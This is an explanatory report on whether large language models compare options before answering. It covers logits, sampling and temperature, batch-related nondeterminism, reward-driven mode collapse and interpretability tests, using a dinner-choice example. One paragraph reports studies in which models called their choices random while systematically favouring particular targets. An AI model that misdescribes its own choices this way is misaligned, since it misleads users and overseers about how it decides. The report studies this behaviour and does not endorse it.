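# Whether large language models weigh alternatives or settle on one option, and what interpretability can show

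## What it would mean for a language model to weigh options

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece, and the answer is often a choice: which file to edit, which refund to grant, which restaurant to book. The model may have compared several options before choosing, settled on one before comparing anything, or only ever represented one. All three can produce the same output, though people tend to assume that the model made a comparison. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this behavioural underdetermination, meaning that an observed choice shows which action the system selected but not which alternatives it represented beforehand.

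Most of what follows uses one small example. A user writes, "Dinner tonight: Bellini, which is five minutes away, or Sakura, which has better reviews but is half an hour off? Reply with one name." The model replies "Sakura".

### From the question to the name

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). "Sakura" might be one token or two. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, and a position's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. In Gemma-4-31B, the open model that Sion studied, each hidden state has 5,376 numbers,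 and Sion recorded 62 such vectors per question at a single position.

Attention, an operation inside the layers, lets a position mix in information from earlier ones. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, the text so far is "refund order please", and the last position takes 44% of its mixture from "order", 31% from "refund" and 25% from itself. The last position of the dinner question can also get information about both restaurants, the walk and the reviews this way, but whether it does has to be tested.

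From that last hidden state the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own learned vector *w*, and its score is the dot product of *w* with the final hidden state *h*, plus a constant *b*: *z = w·h + b*. The following example takes its two-number vectors from Hydari and Iqbal but replaces their customer-service actions with restaurants. The hidden state *h* is (1.0, 0.5). Sakura's vector is (2.0, 1.0) and its constant is zero, which gives a score of 2.5. Bellini's vector is (1.0, 0.5) and its constant is 0.1, which gives 1.35. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in these scores. A decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, which here is "Sakura". The program appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

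Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked where to have dinner, such a model might write a paragraph about reviews and walking distance before naming a restaurant. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) lists training models to reason this way as one of two techniques behind recent advances, along with the use of external tools. A model could compare options in this written reasoning as well as within a single forward pass. Each sentence becomes input for later passes, so a comparison too long for one pass could run across hundreds of them. But the model could also write the whole paragraph to fit a restaurant that its hidden states favoured from the start.

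### Repeatable answers and compared options

People often confuse whether a model gives the same answer every time with whether it compared options to reach that answer.

The first question is about determinism. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a forward pass is a fixed series of arithmetic operations when the input, the model's parameters and the computing conditions are held constant. Greedy decoding adds no randomness. Answers vary in practice mostly because decoders commonly draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. But a model whose output follows strictly from its input could still weigh options, just as a deterministic chess program can compare moves before choosing one.

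Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine that lists its legal moves, lists the opponent's replies to each, gives every resulting position a number, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine. In his example, three moves score +1, −7 and −6, and the machine plays the first. It will play the same move every time it is given the same position, but its choice still depends on the scores of all the moves. If the first move had scored −8, the machine would have played the move worth −6.

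Shannon also listed strategies that involve no weighing. A machine can number the legal moves and always play the first, which is perfectly repeatable, or it can pick a legal move at random, which varies from game to game. A program that scores all its moves and then picks at random among the best three also varies, but it does weigh its options. So a model that answers "Sakura" a hundred times out of a hundred may well have compared the two restaurants every time, and one that splits sixty to forty may never have compared them.

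A harder case is the "dictionary" that Shannon imagined, which lists the correct move for each of roughly 10<sup>43</sup> chess positions. A machine that looks up a move in it does not weigh alternatives, although somebody or something did when filling it in. Training could leave a language model with similar entries, such as a habit of naming the better-reviewed place whatever else the question mentions. In this report, a comparison counts as weighing only if it takes place during the run that produces the answer. The line is not perfectly sharp. Sion points to reinforcement learning designs that store predictions of where actions lead and can choose flexibly without simulating every path again. By this definition, such a system weighs its options if it compares the values of several actions when it chooses.

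### Why nobody can simply look

Anyone can tell whether Shannon's machine weighs options by reading its program. The evaluation is a formula, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and the comparison is an explicit instruction. Nobody wrote such a formula or instruction for a language model. Engineers wrote a training procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its predictions improved. (These numbers are called parameters or "weights", which is unrelated to weighing options.) *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts parameter counts in the trillions and names this scale as one reason researchers still treat such models largely as black boxes. Another difficulty is that a concept such as "too far to walk" is typically a pattern across many neurons, the individual numbers computed inside a layer, and each of those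 neurons also takes part in patterns for unrelated concepts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes activations inside the layers as often "dense and polysemantic", meaning that many are active at once and a single one responds to several concepts. A researcher can therefore print every number in a forward pass and still not know which of them, if any, represent the merits of Bellini.

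### Four tests of weighing

Only indirect evidence is available, so we need to define beforehand what would count as weighing options. Sion says deliberation may involve examining candidate outcomes, evaluating them, and selecting an action by comparing them. We use a similar working definition, in which a model weighs options when it represents more than one, evaluates them, and the comparison determines its output. Relevant new information must also be able to change the result until commitment, the point after which the final choice no longer changes. This definition is only a tool for sorting evidence. It doesn't require experience or awareness, and Shannon's machine meets it.

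| Test | An observation that passes it | An observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Before any name appears, hidden states carry information about the restaurant that the model will reject, and this information changes when that restaurant changes | A method of proven sensitivity finds the coming answer and nothing about the alternative |
| Evaluation | Hidden states carry a value for each restaurant, and worse reviews for Sakura lower Sakura's value | Both restaurants are present, but nothing tracks how good either one is |
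| Causation | The values predict the answer when nobody interferes, and altering them while the question stays the same alters the answer | The model's answers do not follow the values, or altering the values changes nothing |
| Openness | A note that Sakura is closed tonight, added before commitment, turns the answer to Bellini, while an irrelevant note does not | The answer stays "Sakura" although the note arrived early enough to matter |

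The representation test is harder than it looks. Both names appear in the question, so finding them in the hidden states is weak evidence that the model is weighing them. And with only two candidates, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) that can predict which name the model will give can also identify the other by elimination.

Sion ran into versions of both problems. The experiment gave Gemma-4-31B small invented graphs with two opening moves, A and B, and asked for one letter. A probe then tried to identify a particular place on the branch the model did not take, using the hidden state just before the reply. Sion had to drop the original target because in all 300 pilot graphs it coincided with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so it could be found without tracing any path. With a better target, two steps down the branch, the probe was right about both graphs in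 a matched pair for 2.0% of 293 pairs. Uniform guessing among the six candidates would give about 2.8%, and a crude predictor that used only text features and the model's own answer reached 19.5%. A later exploratory version, designed to prevent the elimination shortcut, scored 52.1%, where chance is 50%.

That negative result is weak evidence that Gemma represented only one branch, because Sion's follow-up found that the original probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. We can conclude that a model fails the representation test only if the method we use has already detected this kind of information where it is known to exist.

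To count as an evaluation, the value a model assigns to an option has to depend on that option's merits. A logit alone doesn't show this. Sakura's logit is 2.5 and Bellini's is 1.35, so the model favors Sakura, but a habit of naming the last-listed restaurant would raise Sakura's logit just as good reviews would. Every token in the vocabulary also gets a logit in every forward pass, even where there is nothing to choose between. If logits were enough, every language model would pass the test at every token, and the test would be useless.

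Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for values of that kind in three open models acting as agents in a small grid maze and a simulated web shop. In the maze, they scored each move by the shortest remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of each click from 40 sampled continuations. Probes could recover the ranking of the available actions from the models' hidden states. In the maze, this held even where a known wall forced a detour and plain grid distance to the goal gave the wrong order. This is decent evidence that the models evaluate their options, but the researchers trained the probes on the correct values, so the probes may have computed some of the ranking themselves.

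The same experiment shows why causation needs a separate test. Depending on the model, the probe picked out the best move while the model made a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of the maze states. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the mismatch favoured the probe in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases. In the dinner example, the model's hidden states would rank Bellini higher, but it would reply "Sakura". An observer who ran only the evaluation test would credit the model with a comparison that did not determine its output.

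The next step is to intervene on the hidden states, which can work well outside language. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers altered a game-playing agent's internal state to make it form and carry out worse plans, as evidence that the plans drove its behaviour. But an intervention alone can mislead. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) used 144 two-player games to compare versions of Qwen2.5 from before and after instruction training. The two versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 presentations, and the payoff incentive was about equally readable from their hidden states. This internal signal predicted choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted only in the instruction-trained version. Yet strengthening the signal artificially shifted both versions towards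 the favoured action in games where one action is best whatever the opponent does. The paper therefore distinguishes between whether a signal is available, whether the model ordinarily uses it, and whether changing it can affect the choice. The base version met the first and third conditions, so it would have passed a causation test that relied on intervention alone. This is why the table also includes the requirement that the values predict the answer without intervention.

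Some results support neither conclusion. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has picked a later word in advance, and classifies a case as "can't say" if the word already appears in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense. The dinner question meets the first condition because its possible answers are in the prompt, so an experiment on it would need matched versions that differ in one fact about one restaurant.

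A model that ignores the news of Sakura's closure after committing to a choice may have compared the restaurants carefully a moment earlier, so it fails the test for openness only if the news came before it committed. That moment is hard to identify. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks the probability of an agent's eventual action at successive points in its text. Even where that probability exceeded 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch of preference was 0.089, so a strong preference at one moment is not yet commitment. A model that changes its answer after any interruption is unstable, and its switches are not evidence of weighing, which is why the table includes an irrelevant note. No new text can arrive within a single forward pass, so an experimenter who wants to deliver the news about Sakura during one has to write it into the hidden states at an intermediate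 layer.

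## How scores become a word, and why the same prompt can give different answers

The decoder uses the logits from a forward pass to choose a single token, and much of the variation that users notice comes from this step.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the decoder first converts them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

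*p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)*

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the user or operator chooses. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the dinner question gave "Sakura" a logit of 2.0, "Bellini" 1.5 and "Neither" 0.0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00. They sum to 12.87, so Sakura gets 7.39 / 12.87, or about 57%. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same logits:

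| Temperature | Sakura (2.0) | Bellini (1.5) | Neither (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities in the table unchanged. The probability of Sakura divided by that of Bellini is exp(0.5 / *T*), which is 1.65 at temperature 1 and 2.72 at temperature 0.5. Temperature changes how often the runner-up is sampled, but not the ranking of the tokens.

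### Picking the token

Greedy decoding returns "Sakura" in every row of the table. People often call this temperature zero, although the formula would then divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that when the temperature is set to zero, software usually skips the draw and takes the top token. If two tokens tie, it typically takes the one listed first in the vocabulary.

In random sampling, each token has a range as wide as its probability. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, "Sakura" covers 0 to 0.574, "Bellini" 0.574 to 0.922, and "Neither" 0.922 to 1, so a draw of 0.70 gives "Bellini". At temperature 0.5, the range for "Sakura" extends to 0.721, so the same draw gives "Sakura".

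Many decoders also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2, "Neither" drops out, and "Sakura" and "Bellini" get 62% and 38%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the same two tokens.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed series of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal use a short induction to show why sampled text can therefore be perfectly repeatable. Two copies of a model that start from the same text compute the same probabilities. If their generators are also in the same state, they draw the same number and pick the same token. Their texts still match, so the same argument applies to the next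 token. The argument depends on both copies computing exactly the same logits, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Some commercial services let users set a seed but promise only to try to make the output repeatable.

### The next word and the final answer

The 57% is roughly the chance that the model will recommend Sakura if the reply is a single name, but not if the model writes anything first. The softmax gives probabilities for the next token only. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of every text that ends in that answer. There are too many of those texts to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> continuations of only 20 tokens.

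A model can give the same answer every time under greedy decoding even if most of its sampled replies give a different one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes a paragraph before answering, and its first word is "Reviews" with probability 0.6 or "Walking" with probability 0.4. If 55% of the paragraphs that start with "Reviews" end in Sakura, and 10% of those that start with "Walking" do, Sakura's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 37%. Greedy decoding starts with "Reviews", and if the greedy paragraph from there ends in Sakura, the model will answer "Sakura" every time at temperature zero, while 63% of sampled replies say "Bellini". Estimating the real shares takes many complete samples, as in the experiments on written reasoning described later.

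Small differences also spread, because once two runs differ in one token, the model continues from different text in each. In an agent (a system that acts through software tools), this can change which action the system takes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent whose output names a tool to call. A few different tokens can make the agent escalate to a human instead of looking up an order. The agent then gets different information back, and the two runs may never converge again.

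### Why greedy decoding still varies

The same prompt often gives different text even with no random draw. The provider may have updated the model, or the system may have inserted a different retrieved document or today's date, so that the input only looked the same to the user. But greedy outputs also vary when the model and the full input are identical, because of the arithmetic.

Computers store most fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in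 which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

Language models commonly run in a particularly coarse number format called bfloat16, or BF16. It uses 16 bits per number, of which only 7 store the binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, it can represent just 128 evenly spaced values, 0.125 apart. A logit of 20.05 is rounded to 20.0 and a logit of 20.07 to 20.125, so two almost equal logits end up a full step apart. At temperature 1, a one-step difference between two candidates splits the probability between them 53% to 47%.

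Two other common formats, FP16 and FP32, have finer steps. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's score on a mathematics test varied between hardware set-ups in each format, using greedy decoding. The last column below gives the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The spacing follows from the number of bits.

| Format | Bits for digits | Spacing between 16 and 32 | Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 |
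|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 9.15 points |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.016 | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0 |

Rounding can make two runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions, since the same additions in the same order always round the same way. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's usual forward pass contains no operation in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) add their results in the order they finish. The lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that runs differ because cores finish at unpredictable times. When it repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

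The lab instead attributes the differences to changes in how many requests the server is handling. A server collects requests that arrive around the same time and processes them together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. A user's logits can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between requests. Software whose results don't depend on batch size is called batch-invariant.

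Usually such a shift changes nothing, because the top token leads by far more than a rounding step. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two greedy runs of the same model split. In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The ratio in the first run is 1.133, which matches a logit gap of 0.125, and the gap in the second is almost zero. The two runs therefore seem to have differed by a single BF16 step, which was enough to change the word and everything after it.

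### How often it happens, and how much it matters

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence for the batch explanation.

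The repair makes the model run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions, which the lab had not seriously optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, built on the same work. Anyone who runs their own model and accepts the slowdown can therefore get repeatable greedy output.

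Yuan and colleagues found that the noise can change final answers. They ran four models on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of 9.15 points in the table above is the worst case. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which is larger, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Models that don't write long reasoning varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations of 1.71 and 1.92 points. In long reasoning, a flip has more places to occur and more later text to affect. On MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's responses diverged somewhere across the set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

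A text can change a lot without changing its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this for prefix caching, which saves time by reusing stored computations for prompts that begin alike. Switching it on changed the generated text for 34% to 47% of school-level maths questions, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all three, and between 1.1% and 2.0% of questions went from a right answer to a wrong one.

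Verma ran the same prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch with 127 other prompts. The output from the batch of 8 diverged at token 58 from the others, which were all identical. But when Verma repeated the whole series five times, all the outputs were identical. The first result proves that batching can change a greedy output, but an experiment this small can't establish how often that happens.

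*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports one reason why such tests can disagree. For a small Qwen model on one type of GPU, running a prompt in a batch changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions when the texts were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. At the longer length, the software apparently happened to add numbers in the same order with or without batching. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would miss the effect.

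### Training a model to be more decisive

Since flips need a near-tie, one could try to train the near-ties away. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first checked where flips occur. In FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, and in every one of those cases the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on maths problems with an extra penalty whenever the gap between its top two logits fell below a margin *m*:

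*penalty = max(0, m − (largest logit − second-largest logit))*

The margin is 1.5, which is twice the measured size that 99.9% of batch disturbances stay below for this model. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the leading logit falls by 0.75 while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, the penalty reduced the number of flips by 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that diverged anywhere fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, 0.125, because the training made near-ties rarer but didn't reduce the hardware noise. The method therefore can't guarantee repeatable output. The training runs used only models of around half a billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

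### What the variation says about weighing

If a model's answers split sixty to forty between Sakura and Bellini because of sampling, the model had finished its forward pass before the decoder drew a number, and the logits would have been the same under greedy decoding. Any comparison of the restaurants therefore took place in the layers that produced those logits. The split alone doesn't show that the model considered both restaurants or was torn between them.

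A standard forward pass never branches, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so sampling does not mean that the network tries out different lines of thought at random. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only some of their sub-networks, but the input determines which ones. Chance can still affect a longer reply indirectly, since one draw may lead to a paragraph that sets the walk against the reviews and another to a paragraph that mentions only the reviews. The first paragraph may well involve a real comparison, but the evidence for it would have to come from how the model processes that paragraph.

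Engineers can also compare a model's answers outside the model. A common technique called self-consistency samples several chains of thought and returns the most frequent answer. This counts answers without evaluating them, so by our definition it isn't weighing. A program that generates five answers and returns the one a second model scores highest does weigh options, even if the model that wrote them never represented more than one at a time.

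Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, take nearly the opposite view and call variability the heart of "artificial cognition". They argue that a language model is a distribution over outputs rather than a function with one answer, and that insisting on a single repeatable output hides its uncertainty, its rare failures and its alternative routes to a solution. They are right that one greedy answer can mislead, as the restaurant example with 37% and 63% shows. But their argument is about what an observer learns from many samples, and it doesn't show that any one run compared alternatives. Outputs can also be both varied and repeatable, since batch-invariant software with a different fixed seed for each sample would give varied texts that anyone could reproduce exactly. Joshi and colleagues also separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and ask that variation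 reflect the model's uncertainty rather than the noise.

Numerical noise is even weaker evidence of weighing. A flip shows that two tokens had almost the same logit at that point, but often they don't represent rival options. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" describe the same birthplace, and "know" and "have" are just ways to continue a sentence. Even a near-tie between "Sakura" and "Bellini" could come from learned word patterns rather than an evaluation of either restaurant.

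The same caution applies when variation disappears. The penalty that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used rewards a clear lead for whichever token is already ahead, regardless of whether that token is correct or what evidence supports it. Their model gave steadier answers afterwards, but nothing in the training had required it to compare options more carefully.

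## Why repeated samples often return the same favourite

Random sampling produces varied answers only when several answers have a substantial probability. If a model gives "Sakura" a probability of 97%, random sampling will return it about 97 times in 100. Assistant models often give one answer this much probability, even when many others would satisfy the request equally well.

### Random numbers, coin flips and metaphors

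The simplest test is to ask for a random choice, since no answer is then better than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put several such requests to one model, 200 times each. The model returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% when asked for one from 1 to 10. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads in 85%. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model favoured 37 instead, returning it in 52% of calls. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 when choosing between 1 and 100.

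The language of the prompt also matters. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models asked to toss a coin gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but almost always gave the same side in another. When asked for an integer from −10 to 10, most of the models tested favoured ±3 and ±7, though the answers of GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-fast varied moderately.

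Models sometimes claim that such choices are random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) checked this claim for two open models that had to choose between options in tests of social bias. Random answers would score about 50% on the paper's measure, but the models scored between 65% and 98%, so they kept selecting a particular target while calling the choice random. *Value Leakage* (2026) ran a related test of random picks between two activities on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers.

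In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model at temperature 1. They compared the answers using embeddings, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Across the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity between a model's answers to one query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In the paper's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

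*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models and found only one big favourite, a river, which appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other answers used sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and dozens of rarer images. In the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

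They also criticised the baseline. Answers to unrelated questions are bound to differ, so any two answers to the same question look alike by comparison. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor express different ideas, yet such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. Nobody has a matched sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human favourite. The evidence that models have strong favourites is good, but it doesn't establish that they are less varied than people.

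Sampling can change a story's details without changing its plot. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples they print, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. The stories differ in details such as the coffee mug and the book on the nightstand. Counting distinct texts would therefore overstate how many different stories the model produces.

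### How reward training narrows the choice

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most probable value. They mostly attribute it to post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict the next word, into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu-3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems, and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between answers. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on pairs of answers ranked by preference.

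Reward training gives a mathematical reason to expect some of this. It assigns each answer *y* a reward *r(y)*, often computed by a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. Training then looks for probabilities *p(y)* that give a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

*maximise Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p<sub>ref</sub>(y)]*

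The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. *β* sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

To find the best *p*, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. Adding probability to *y* changes the objective at a rate of *r(y) − β log[p(y) / p<sub>ref</sub>(y)] − β*. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise a further move would help. So *log[p(y) / p<sub>ref</sub>(y)]* equals *r(y)/β* plus a constant, which gives

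*p(y) = p<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, training multiplies the original odds by *exp(reward gap / β)*.

Suppose the reference model gives Sakura and Bellini equal probability, and *β* is 0.1. If Sakura's reward is 0.1 higher, the odds in its favour become *e* to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If its reward is 1 higher, the odds become *e*<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. A thousand samples would then have about a 4% chance of including at least one "Bellini". If each name is one token, raising the temperature to 2 would take the square root of the odds, leaving them at about 148 to 1.

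*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible before keeps a nonzero probability. That is true, but a user would never notice an answer whose probability is 1 in 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, and the penalty only counteracts this tendency.

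The formula describes the ideal end point of training. A real run may stop well short of it, and the rewards and *β* differ between models, so we can't use the formula to predict how narrow a given model's answers will be.

### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

The formula has a gap as an explanation of the jokes and stories. If two answers have the same reward, their odds stay as they were in the reference model, so equally good jokes should all survive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters break such ties by favouring familiar text. They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

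*r(y) = r<sub>true</sub>(y) + α log p<sub>ref</sub>(y)*

Putting this into the optimum gives

*p(y) ∝ p<sub>ref</sub>(y)<sup>1 + α/β</sup> exp(r<sub>true</sub>(y)/β)*

Any positive *α* makes the exponent larger than one, which increases the lead of whichever option was already ahead. If two equally good jokes start at 60% and 40%, and *α* and *β* are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first joke rises to 69%. If *α* is 0.4 and *β* is still 0.1, it rises to 88%.

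To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An increase of one standard deviation in the probability gap raised the odds of getting the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

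This is reasonable evidence that more familiar answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the cause. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a clearer answer may also be more probable. The comparison in the four extra datasets didn't control for correctness, and one of those datasets used ratings from GPT-4 rather than people. The estimates of *α* are also based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they can't be used directly to calculate how much a model should narrow.

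In the Tulu-3 results, about 70% of the fall in diversity had already happened after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference data was used, so a bias in preference ratings can't explain that part. Some of the base model's variety may have come from not following the request, though. Fine-tuning on examples also doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match, and that fine-tuning could bring diversity closer to the target whether it started too high or too low. The familiarity bias is therefore a plausible contributor, but probably not the main cause in every model.

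### When the right answer was available

Questions with one correct answer can also show how much probability a model gives to an answer it doesn't return. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions each, using greedy decoding. For every wrong answer, they measured how much probability the correct one had at the first token by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of it. In one example, "Saint", "C", "St" and other tokens that could begin a name for Saint Basil's Cathedral had a combined probability of 50.1%. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", which had the highest probability of any single token, at 31.2%.

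The paper calls a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct one had at least 20% on this measure. "Commitment" here refers to the token that starts the answer, a narrower meaning than the point after which a choice can no longer change. In the nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families.

Those figures overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of the failures, the model's first token matched the correct answer and the reply went wrong later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Smith. Failures where the first token didn't match the correct answer, which is a stricter test, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

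The table compares models before and after instruction tuning. The strict shares for the base models follow from the paper's counts.

| Model | Wrong answers with at least 20% on the correct one | Strict cases, as a share of wrong answers | Average probability of the wrong first token in strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 18% | 1.7% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
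| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 40% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 42% | 6.0% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |

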